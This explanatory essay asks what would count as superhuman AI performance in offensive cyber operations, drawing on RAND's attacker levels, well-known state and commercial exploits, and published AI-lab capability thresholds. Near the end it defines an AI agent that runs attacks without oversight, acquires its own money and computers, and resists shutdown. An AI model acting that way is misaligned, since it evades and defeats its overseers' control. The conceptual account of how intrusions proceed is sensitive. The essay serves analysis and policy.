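# What would count as superhuman performance in offensive cyber operations

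## What does an offensive cyber operation involve, and what does "superhuman" mean?

An offensive cyber operation is a planned attempt to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' consent. Intelligence services, armed forces and criminal gangs run such operations, and companies pay testers to rehearse them with permission. For decades, people did the thinking and used software for repetitive tasks. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act over many steps, now do a growing share of the thinking, and some researchers already call the results "superhuman".

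"Superhuman" is hard to define for offensive cyber operations because an operation consists of many different tasks, and a system may beat everyone at one and do badly at another. The word could also mean better than most people, better than everyone, or better than everyone by a very wide margin.

### One operation from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants to steal designs from Calder Pumps, an invented company of two hundred people that makes pumps for waterworks. The company's network has a public website, a login page for staff working from home, staff laptops, a directory server (the machine that controls who may log on where) and an engineering server with the pump designs, which only twelve engineers are allowed to open.

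Attackers choose a target before they do any hacking. A foreign intelligence service might pick Calder because of the waterworks it supplies. A criminal gang would weigh the price the designs could fetch against the weeks of skilled labour needed to steal them. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that the scarcity of such labour has pushed attackers towards either a few valuable targets or generic automated attacks on thousands. A firm of middling value, like Calder, rarely got an attacker's full attention.

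Next the attacker gathers information. Calder's website names its engineers, a job advert mentions the firm's brand of remote-login software, and an outside scan shows which of its machines respond to connections from the internet. The attacker also rents servers to work from.

Attackers usually get in by deceiving an employee or using a flaw. Suppose the remote-login software has a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone break a system's security rules. The attacker has an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to do something forbidden, in this case log on without a password. If the software's maker released a patch last month and Calder's one overworked administrator hasn't installed it yet, an old exploit will work. If nobody who could fix the flaw knows about it, the vulnerability is a *zero-day*, and no patch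 exists. Zero-days don't necessarily take skill to find, since some are simple mistakes that nobody had looked for.

The attacker now controls one machine, but only with the rights of a low-privilege account. To gain more privileges, the attacker exploits a second vulnerability, this time in the machine's operating system, and becomes its administrator. A series of exploits in which each provides the access the next one needs is called an *exploit chain*. As administrator, the attacker can get at saved passwords and use them to move between machines until reaching the directory server, which can grant access to the engineering server.

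Throughout the operation, the attacker has to stay unnoticed. Calder pays an outside firm to watch its logs for odd behaviour, so the attacker works slowly and tries to make the activity look like an administrator's routine work. The attacker then copies out the designs, which is the objective. A spy would like Calder never to find out, while an extortionist eventually has to tell Calder in order to demand a ransom.

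Calder is a soft target. A *hardened target* is a system whose owners have added layers of defence, so that one flaw is rarely enough to take it over. For example, the login page might require a second proof of identity, and the engineering server might sit on a separate network. The chain of steps is longer against such a target, and one failed step can end the operation or reveal it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which breaks an operation down in more detail. Its section on company networks has 15 "tactics", each a goal that an attacker pursues, and 222 techniques for reaching them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). There were 14 tactics until April 2026, when the editors split the goal of evading defences into two, roughly avoiding detection and disabling the defences. Before the split, evading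 defences had 47 techniques, more than any other goal, while moving between machines had 9. These counts depend on how the editors divide things up, but they may reflect how much of an attacker's work is escaping notice.

### Ahead at one stage, behind at another

These stages require different skills, and an attacker who has one may lack another. Writing an email that fools an engineer requires a sense of how her colleagues write. Finding the flaw in the login software requires reading code patiently for a long time. Moving through the network requires piecing together partial clues, and staying unnoticed requires a sense of what the person watching the logs considers normal. A team of people can give each job to a specialist.

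AI agents' abilities are also uneven, though the evidence for this is messy. Zhuo and colleagues gathered the best scores of AI agents on widely used security tests as of the start of 2026. Agents scored 55% on CyBench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles; 28.9% on CyberGym, which gives the agent a whole software project and asks for an input that triggers a vulnerability, with no hint about where it is; and 12.5% on CVE-bench, which asks for attacks on known flaws. These scores are now old, and the spread between them matters more than the scores themselves. Some of that spread comes from the tests, because even tests of nominally the same ability can disagree widely. Two tests of spotting vulnerabilities gave 12.9% and 77.8%. The comparison also includes no human scores, so it cannot show where agents are better or worse than people. Zhuo and colleagues add that chaining exploits is much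 harder for agents than reconnaissance. This is plausible, but they also point out that existing tests do not cover chaining, so the claim is an expert judgement that has not yet been measured.

A little arithmetic shows why unevenness matters so much. Suppose an operation has seven stages, all of which must succeed, and suppose (unrealistically) that success at one has no bearing on success at the next. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at six of the stages and 10% of the time at the seventh completes the whole operation with probability

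0.99⁶ × 0.10 ≈ 0.094,

or a little over nine times in a hundred. A merely competent team with an 80% chance at every stage manages 0.80⁷ ≈ 0.21, more than twice as often. One could call the system superhuman at six-sevenths of the job, and Calder would still be right to fear the team more.

That holds if the attacker wants Calder's designs in particular. An attacker who would accept any firm's designs can try a thousand similar firms and expect about 94 successes. Zhuo and colleagues assume this second kind of attacker, who wants the largest total profit from a large population of victims and hardly cares about individual failures. So anyone who claims that a system is superhuman at "cyber operations" needs to specify which stage they mean, or that they mean the whole operation, and whether the attacker needs a particular target.

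### Better than most, better than all, greatly better than all

Chess has already been through the stages of the argument that cyber operations are going through now, and it keeps three claims apart nicely.

In 1997 the Aegon chess tournament in The Hague set fifty people against fifty programs over six rounds. The programs won narrowly, by 151½ points to 148½. Yet the best human, Yona Kosashvili, won all six of his games, while the best program scored only 4½. The programs were better than most of the human players, a mixed but strong group, but not better than all of them. The equivalent claim for cyber operations is that a system outperforms most professionals. That would matter a good deal in practice, since a mediocre criminal could then rent the skill of a good one, but it would not mean that the system outperforms the best professionals.

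That same May, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The result is weak evidence that a machine was better than every human, because it rests on one six-game match, decided by a single point, and led to a lasting dispute over whether the conditions favoured the computer. Below, *superhuman* is used in this second sense, to mean better than every human at the work in question.

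The free chess program Stockfish now has a rating of about 3650 on a computer rating list, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. The ratings come from separate pools of players, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the gap in strength. But the last major match between a champion and a machine took place in 2006, and there has been little reason to hold another. Machines were arguably superhuman in 1997 and are certainly superhuman now, by a much larger margin.

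Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a 2016 wiki entry on the AI safety research site AI Alignment Forum, defines a scale for performance within one domain that accounts for the margin over humans. A "par-human" system does about as well as most people. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" system beats all humans by a significant margin, and an "optimal" one cannot be improved on. In chess, Deep Blue was weakly superhuman at best, while Stockfish is strongly superhuman.

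Stockfish greatly exceeds humans at chess, but it is not superintelligent under the standard definition, which also requires breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. His earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) explicitly set the bar at the best human brains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) proposes the word "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator, and mentions "narrow superintelligence" as an alternative.

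An AI system that broke into networks far better than any person and could do nothing else would be a savant. It is doubtful that such a system could exist, because so much of the Calder operation depended on language, judgement about people and a guess at what the designs were worth. An attacker far better than all humans at every stage would need to be far better at quite a lot of things. But being far better at hacking is still distinct from being far better across a broad range of tasks, and showing that a system beats the best human hackers does not show that it does so by a wide margin or that it has broader abilities.

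The chess comparison is limited because chess has fixed rules, one opponent and an undisputed result, whereas Calder's attacker can skip the login page and telephone the help desk. Yudkowsky similarly argues that no intelligence can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses within the rules, but one that badly wanted to win might sabotage the opponent outside them. A ceiling on what an attacker can achieve through one route into a network therefore doesn't establish a ceiling on what it can achieve overall.

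### Ways of being better

So far "better" has meant a higher chance of success. Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three ways an intellect could be superior. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on the book, gives the example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

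Those notes also explain why one fast worker is better than many workers at normal speed. Someone searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. Extra workers help when a job can be split into parts, but they have to spend effort sharing what they find. At Calder, the job of checking every internet-facing machine can be divided easily, but developing an exploit chain can't, because each link depends on the one before it.

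Copies of an AI system may suffer less from this than people do. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), operators can copy an AI system's memory state along with its code, and more computing power can speed up its reasoning in sequence or in parallel. A copy of an agent that has already mapped Calder's network starts with that map, so it doesn't need the week that a new recruit to a human team needs to learn the network.

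In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron instead name four dimensions: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They argue that AI agents need to excel in only one to be useful, and will probably excel in all four eventually. They do not define these terms, but a natural reading is that speed is the time one operation takes, scale is how many run at once, scope is the range of tasks and systems the agent can handle, and sophistication is how difficult and inventive the attacks are.

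The essay's weakest claim is about sophistication. It says that agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite hackers in this respect, but later says that the most skilled people will likely keep an edge for now. Both could be true of different tasks, but the essay's examples mostly concern volume and speed. The AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards, after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. Seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Neither figure shows that a skilled person with enough time would have missed any of them. Clive Robinson, commenting on the essay, complained that "sophistication" there meant doing known things faster and at greater scale. That complaint is fair, and it doesn't depend on his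 much broader claim that language models cannot reason at all. Zhuo and colleagues similarly use "superhuman cyber attacks" to describe agents that carry out whole attacks faster and more effectively than people but may not routinely discover new zero-days.

We can distinguish these by what people would need to match an attacker's successes. People could match those of a *faster attacker* if they had more time or staff, and those of a *better-informed attacker* if they had the same knowledge of the target and of past attacks. A *qualitatively superior attacker* succeeds where people would fail even with ample time, ample staff and the same information. These categories correspond roughly to the older vocabularies as follows.

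| Kind of attacker | What people would need to match it | Bostrom's form | Dimension in the Schneier essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | More time or more hands | Speed; collective | Speed; scale |
| Better-informed | The same knowledge of the target and of past attacks | No form of its own | Scope, in part |
| Qualitatively superior | Nothing of this kind would suffice | Quality | Sophistication, where it means more than known methods done well |

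The middle row fits Bostrom's categories least well, because he was sorting kinds of intellect, and knowing the layout of Calder's network is not part of intellect. Scope depends partly on knowledge and partly on the number of workers. An agent that can handle forty brands of login software may have read forty manuals, but a firm could also cover them by hiring forty specialists. The rows can also overlap over time, since a fast enough attacker might use its speed to work out better methods.

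Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives a reason to think the rows for speed and information are nonetheless the right ones to separate from quality. If intelligence at some task has an upper bound, as it does in perfectly played chess, then two players who reach that bound can differ only in speed and in the information available to them. Some stages of the Calder operation have a low bound. Once an attacker has a complete and correct list of the machines that face the internet, greater intelligence can't improve it. An AI system can produce the list sooner, or start with half of it from an earlier attack. If an attacker is qualitatively superior, that superiority will have to show in another stage, perhaps the exploit chain.

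## Which humans must the system beat?

"Better than every human" can mean better than any individual or better than people working together. In chess the difference is small. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The difference is larger in attacks on networks, because specialists can divide the work, and a well-chosen team can finish an operation that none of its members could finish alone. A claim that a system is superhuman therefore needs a *comparator*, the person, team or institution with which its performance is compared.

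### From one professional to all experts at once

The lowest standard worth using is a typical professional, such as a tester Calder Pumps might hire for two weeks to look for weaknesses. A system could beat this person and still fall far short of the best human work, since most testers have never found a zero-day in a phone and aren't hired to look for one. Firms that sell automated testing have a reason to choose this comparison, because their customers would otherwise hire the tester. XBOW's first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard is a similar comparison, though against a stronger and more mixed field.

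Another possible comparator is the best individual, as in chess and on Yudkowsky's scale. This works only for one task at a time, because no one is best at every kind of hacking. For finding a flaw in a given program, for example, the system would have to beat the leading specialist in that kind of program. The person who best understands how an iPhone's processor protects its memory is probably not the best at forging digital signatures, and either specialist might be bad at writing phishing emails.

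Some tasks need several specialists. Building an exploit chain for a phone might take one person who knows the messaging software, another who knows the operating system and a third who knows the chip. For these tasks, the fair comparison is with the best team anyone could assemble. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a top professional team of five as the comparison.

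Even an excellent team of five lacks much of what a leading intelligence agency has: a stock of unused zero-days, servers around the world, linguists, and colleagues who have studied the same target for ten years. A system that beat such an agency over a whole operation would be better than any institution that has carried out a cyberattack. Researchers who advise AI companies on protecting their models tend to compare systems with these agencies because they expect the agencies to try to steal the models.

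All human experts together would be a harder opponent still. Nobody has ever assembled them, and rival agencies would be unlikely to share their secrets, so this comparator is nearly useless for a test, though it is useful for a thought experiment. The closest real approximation is the open research community, where someone can publish a puzzle and wait for the right person to recognise it. Even Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to outperform only existing systems, which include the agencies but not a hypothetical union of them. A system that could beat all experts together, when they had ample time and the same information, would be a qualitatively superior attacker almost by definition, because there would be no more experts to add to the human side.

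One could also judge an attacker against the defenders it must get past, but the defenders' success depends on their own tools and budgets as well as on the attacker's skill.

### With or without AI

Human attackers have always used software, so any sensible comparison includes their scanners and debuggers. Deciding whether to let them use AI agents is harder.

If the human side may use the system under test, the system can hardly win, since people can match it by handing it the whole job. The comparison then measures whether people add anything to the system's work. That is worth knowing, but a system could be far better than any unaided human and still benefit from a person's hint about which of Calder's servers matters. If the humans may instead use last year's AI, the standard rises every year, and a system that doesn't improve could stop counting as superhuman.

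These comparisons are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model should consider how much it adds to the AI that attackers already have. Someone asking whether the system does what people cannot should compare it with people who have ordinary tools and no AI agents. "Superhuman" fits the second question better. The second comparison also has a more stable baseline, because what people achieved before AI agents could do much of the work won't change, although the public may learn more about it.

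### RAND's five levels

The most detailed published ladder of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and five colleagues asked what it would take to stop the theft of a trained AI model. Their report, published by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), sorts offensive operations into five "operational capacity" levels, abbreviated OC1 to OC5. Each describes the most capable operation that belongs in it:

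| Level | Comparable workforce | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access with far fewer other resources |
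| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from various professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades, and state resources |

The levels classify operations, and one agency can work at several of them. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states give highest priority. So "as good as a top intelligence agency" is ambiguous, because a system could match the agency's ordinary work but fall well short of its best.

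The steps between levels are also uneven. An OC4 operation takes 100 person-years of work, at up to $100,000 per person-year. If "years" at OC5 means three, an OC5 operation takes 3,000 person-years, at up to about $330,000 per person-year. From OC4 to OC5, labour would then increase thirtyfold and the maximum budget per person-year about threefold, and the people are also more skilled.

OC5 would be an odd standard for a single task, because a thousand people can't all look for the same flaw in one program, and the best specialist may do as well without the other 999. It makes much more sense for an operation. An attack can fail at its weakest stage, as the arithmetic for Calder showed, and a large institution can put a specialist on every stage, rehearse, and try again by another route. It also has more routes to try. RAND examined 38 methods of attack and judged eight of them probably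 infeasible at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. If superhuman means better than every human, then a system carrying out an operation has to beat the strongest operations that humans have mounted, which are those at OC5.

However, much of an agency's strength has nothing to do with hacking. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Calder's attacker could be worse than an AI system at every digital stage and still get the pump designs first by recruiting one of the twelve engineers. A fair comparison either gives the AI system the same spies and legal cover or limits both sides to what they can do through computers. The second is much easier to arrange and is probably what most people have in mind when they ask about superhuman hacking.

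The budget in the table covers only the specific operation, and a state that has spent decades building tools and access can reuse them. RAND points out that one more attack therefore costs such a state much less than developing it from scratch would. An AI system with a billion dollars and no such stockpile would start behind an OC5 operation with the same budget.

RAND collected estimates that put North Korea's spending on cyber operations at around $400 million to $800 million, so one OC5 operation at the full budget would cost more than the upper figure. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. Its fiscal 2025 request for all cyberspace activities, including protection of its own networks, was $14.5 billion, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Money alone hasn't been enough. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence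 and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that attackers have struggled to assemble the expertise needed for sophisticated attacks at scale, and that this is one reason cyber operations have rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists expected.

RAND's numbers are informed guesses. RAND interviewed 32 people for the report, developed the levels in consultation with experts, and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. When the experts rated which methods each level could use, they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the levels are least certain at the top, where they would be used to judge a claim of superhuman performance. Even so, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas, and Dean bases his forecasts on them.

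### Four operations on record

OC5 specifies what resources attackers have, but not what they can achieve with them. Four well-documented cases give some indication. They may not all belong at OC5, since their budgets are secret and one was a commercial product. But all four predate AI agents that could have done much of the work, and security researchers consider them among the most advanced attacks ever caught.

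**Stuxnet**, discovered in 2010, was a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. It used four Windows zero-days and reached machines that had no internet connection. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

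The operation needed different specialists who understood Windows, the Siemens controllers that ran the machinery, how centrifuges fail, and the layout of this particular plant. A good specialist might have managed any one part, but even the best individual hacker would have been a poor comparator for the whole, because someone can be an expert in Windows without knowing how fast a centrifuge can spin before it breaks.

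Flame, spyware that investigators found in the Middle East in May 2012, shows what secret research can produce. To make Windows computers accept it as an update from Microsoft, its makers had to forge a digital signature. A digital signature covers a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function. If two different files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is valid for the other. MD5, an old hash function, had a known weakness that let an attacker take two different opening passages and compute extra blocks of data that made the fingerprints match. Flame's makers got a neglected part of Microsoft's licensing system to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then transferred the signature to another certificate with the same fingerprint, which let them sign software.

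Flame's makers used a new variant of this attack, as CWI, the Dutch research institute where the cryptographer Marc Stevens worked, reported at the time. Stevens had helped develop the public version and at first assumed they had copied it, but he came to believe that designing the variant required world-class cryptanalysis. In eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, he suggested that they might have been developing the variant before June 2009, when his team's attack became public.

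The secret method looks less impressive on closer inspection. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of it from the one surviving certificate. Their best-fitting version needs about 2^49.3 evaluations of MD5's basic step, or some 40,000 hours on one processor core. That is about 27 times the estimated 2^44.55 evaluations the public attack needs. They proved that even with ideal settings the secret attack needs at least 2^46.6, about four times as many as the public one. They found real expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques".

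The choice of method also hints at how much computing power its makers had. An anonymous reviewer of the paper observed that a simpler search, needing 2^64.85 steps, would have made a new method unnecessary. At the same rate, that search would take about 220,000 years on one core, so the makers presumably couldn't spare that much computing, unless they already had the more sophisticated attack for other reasons.

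This case complicates RAND's ladder, whose levels are cumulative by definition, so OC5 can do everything the lower levels can. A probable state operation did worse at this one task than a handful of academics who published their work. The best human performance at a task may therefore come from a university, even when an agency is best at carrying out an operation.

**FORCEDENTRY** was an iPhone exploit that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments as part of its spyware. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, captured a copy used against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero team, analyzed it. The phone processed the malicious file on arrival, so the victim didn't have to click on anything. The flaw was in code for reading an image format designed in the 1990s for office scanners.

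Attackers who have corrupted a phone's memory usually need to run calculations to work out what to do next, but this image format has no way to run a program. NSO's engineers used more than 70,000 of the format's drawing commands as elementary logical operations and combined them into a small computer inside the image decoder, which ran the next stage of the attack. Beer and Groß called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen, and judged that NSO's abilities rivalled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states".

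FORCEDENTRY mainly shows what skilled people can do with time. The individual logical operations are elementary, but building a computer out of them in such an awkward place takes patience as well as a very good idea. Beer and Groß don't estimate how long it took, so the amount of labour is inferred from the result. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) covers a later NSO attack that also used an obscure image format in a message and required no click. A private team can evidently match a top agency at this kind of work, which supports using the best team for the task as a separate comparator.

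**Operation Triangulation** also attacked iPhones through a message that needed no click, and its targets included researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky. Three of the company's analysts, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), found a chain of four zero-days, one of them in a font instruction dating from the early 1990s. The chain contained two very large and largely separate exploits for the same flaws in the core of the operating system, so the attackers apparently had enough resources to duplicate some of their work. The analysts, who had reported more than thirty zero-days found in real attacks, called this the most sophisticated chain they had ever seen.

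The last barrier puzzled the analysts. Recent iPhones have a hardware protection that should hold even after an attacker can write to the core of the operating system. The attackers got past it by using a feature of Apple's chip that Apple's own software on the phone never uses. The analysts found no reference to the feature in the firmware or the public source code. To use it, the attackers also had to supply a correct check value with each piece of data, and they computed that value from a table that the analysts could find nowhere else.

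Larin and colleagues published the details and asked for explanations. Within two weeks, an outside hardware expert, Hector Martin, recognised the check value as an error-correcting code, which suggested that the feature gave direct access to the chip's fast temporary memory. This is a small example of how pooling all experts can help, since an outsider identified something that the people who knew the attack best had missed.

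So the attackers knew about undocumented hardware, but nobody has established how they learned about it. Martin's discovery made it more plausible that they worked it out by experiment, though they would have had to resolve many unknowns. They might also have learned it from a leak or from a mistake in an old software release. The source matters for the comparison because, if they read about the feature in a stolen document, a system that failed to find it might lack only that document. But if they worked it out from the chip itself, they set a very high standard for hardware research.

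### The operations that nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from discovered operations. The best operations may stay hidden, so comparing a system with Stuxnet or Triangulation may mean comparing it with attackers who made mistakes.

According to RAND, most of the groups that run long, patient intrusions operate for years before anyone notices. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate" how feasible and how frequent advanced attacks are. Staying unnoticed is part of an attacker's skill, so the public sample is probably weakest as evidence of that skill.

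Evidence from cryptography is mixed on how much better hidden work is likely to be than published work. Flame's secret method was worse than the published one, and Fillinger and Stevens saw no obvious reason for its makers to hold back anything better, because no publicly known technique could then have exposed it. But secret research has sometimes been far ahead. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers by tracking how small changes spread through them, in the early 1990s. IBM's cipher designers had known about it since 1974 and kept quiet after talks with the US National Security Agency. RAND also reports many cases of states developing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else found them. A hidden lead seems even more likely in phone hardware, because fewer academics work on it and the manufacturer holds most of the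 documents.

Despite this objection, the known operations set a minimum for what people can do. If an AI system with comparable time and resources can't produce anything like FORCEDENTRY, it isn't superhuman at attacking phones, whatever else the agencies have. If it produces something better, it has beaten the best *known* human work, but we don't know how far that falls below the best actual work.

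Defining the top level by resources, as RAND does, makes it possible to describe a fair opponent without knowing any secrets, but nobody is going to hire a thousand experts for several years to run the contest. An intelligence agency could come closer by testing a system on problems its own staff have already solved in secret, but it would have good reasons not to publish the results, since they would reveal what the staff can do.

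## Where do published capability levels put the line?

AI companies can't wait for an intelligence agency to run that test, because before each release they have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough at hacking to need extra protection. OpenAI and Google have published *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which they would decide that it is. These thresholds are the closest thing to official definitions of dangerous hacking ability, and none of them includes a comparison with human hackers. Most definitions that do include one come from researchers rather than from the companies' safety policies.

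### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber operations. A model reaches *High* if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling these operations. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. At this level, OpenAI worries about more of the attacks that already happen, so a model that is only faster than existing attackers could reach High.

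A model reaches *Critical* if it meets either of two conditions. It meets the zero-day condition if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention". It meets the novel-strategy condition if it can come up with "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. If Calder were a hardened target, "get the pump designs" would be such a goal.

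This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published that September, repeats both conditions almost word for word. The company was still rating models "Critical" in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

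OpenAI's table of thresholds gives no number for "many", no test for "novel" and no success rate, so it is unclear whether a model that produced an exploit once in a hundred attempts would count. *Path to Astra* also paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker because it allows a person to help with a few steps.

If we read "team" for "model", a top agency very likely already qualifies as Critical, though the public record can't confirm it. Stuxnet's makers carried out a novel strategy against a hardened target, presumably starting from a goal about as general as "slow down the enrichment programme", so they meet the novel-strategy condition. The zero-day condition is harder to judge. NSO's engineers and the makers of Triangulation each broke into one kind of hardened system, the iPhone, and breaking into "many" would probably take an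 agency with several such teams. The phrase "without human intervention" makes no sense for a human team, and that autonomy is the main difference between a Critical model and people who already exist.

States have already done these things, which seems to clash with OpenAI's general description of Critical capabilities as bringing a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track probably explain the difference. A harm counts as "net new" if it could not have been caused at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with the tools of about 2021. An attack like Stuxnet would therefore be net new if a lone criminal could mount it, even though states already have. Similarly, OpenAI's stated fear at the Critical level is catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors".

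Elsewhere in the same table, OpenAI says that one way for a model to be Critical at improving AI itself is to be "a superhuman research-scientist agent". So the company was willing to define a threshold relative to people but chose not to for cyber operations.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, criticises the High threshold as vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it replaces them. This is a good objection, because a model that tripled every mediocre criminal's productivity but always needed the criminal could do great damage and arguably never reach High. The commentary also calls the Critical threshold extremely high, but by September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra met it.

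### Google's expected harm, and Anthropic's missing row

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" means help to an attacker, and "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. A model can reach the threshold without acting alone, doing anything new or even being good at cyber operations, as long as attackers who use it do enough extra damage.

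A rough formula shows how far this is from a test of skill. Expected harm per year is about

N × p × D,

where N is the number of attempted attacks, p the chance that one succeeds and D the average damage when it does. Take some invented numbers. Ordinary gangs make 100,000 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $10 million of damage each time, for a total of $20 billion. A model then lets them make 250,000 attempts and succeed 10% of the time. The total rises to $250 billion. Now take a top agency that runs 100 operations a year, succeeds at half of them and does $100 million of damage with each success. A model that made the agency infallible would add only $5 billion. The first model leaves the gangs far worse than the best humans and adds 46 times as much harm as the second, which makes its users better than any human team.

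Skill can still dominate the formula if it opens up targets that nobody could reach before, because D might then be enormous. But whether it does depends on the targets and their defenders as well as on the model. Google takes this into account by recommending only fairly modest security against theft for models at this level, on the grounds that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the damage from a stolen one. In April 2026, Google also added lower, early-stage thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but none for cyber.

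Outsiders would struggle to check a threshold that consists of an estimate of expected harm, because the estimate depends on guesses about how many people will attack, and whom. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and this criticism applies especially to a threshold of this kind.

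The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking ability might matter to the misalignment threshold, which covers systems with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, but Anthropic doesn't specify a level of hacking ability. The policy covers only part of the company's safety work, so the omission doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores the subject.

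The threshold for novel weapons is still a useful model for a human-relative cyber threshold. An AI system crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The equivalent for hacking would be a system that could replace the chip expert on a team trying to build something like Triangulation. Such a system would equal the best people without surpassing them. Anthropic's reason for choosing this comparison is also about harm, since scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. A threshold can therefore be defined by comparison with people and still be meant to prevent harm.

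### Definitions that do name people

A *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*, or HACCA, is an AI system that can run whole attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It must also sustain itself by obtaining its own computers and money, coordinating its copies and resisting shutdown. A system that found zero-days better than anyone but needed a person to rent its servers would not be a HACCA. The minimum standard is RAND's OC3, the level of ten experienced professionals. An elite team easily exceeds that level, and a HACCA could be two levels below the best human operations. The definition emphasizes autonomy because a system whose operators lost control of it would become an attacker in its own right, even if it were no more capable than a criminal gang.

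*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by percentile of skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale applies to single tasks as well as to general ability, and the paper grades autonomy separately.

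Percentiles work less well for hacking than for essay writing. Suppose 5,000 people in the world can write exploits for modern phones. Fifty of them would still be better than a system at the 99th percentile, and those 50 might include everyone who can build an exploit chain like Triangulation. Most of the skill differences of interest would then fall between "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The percentiles also rank individuals rather than teams, and the top level doesn't distinguish a narrow lead over the best human from a huge one.

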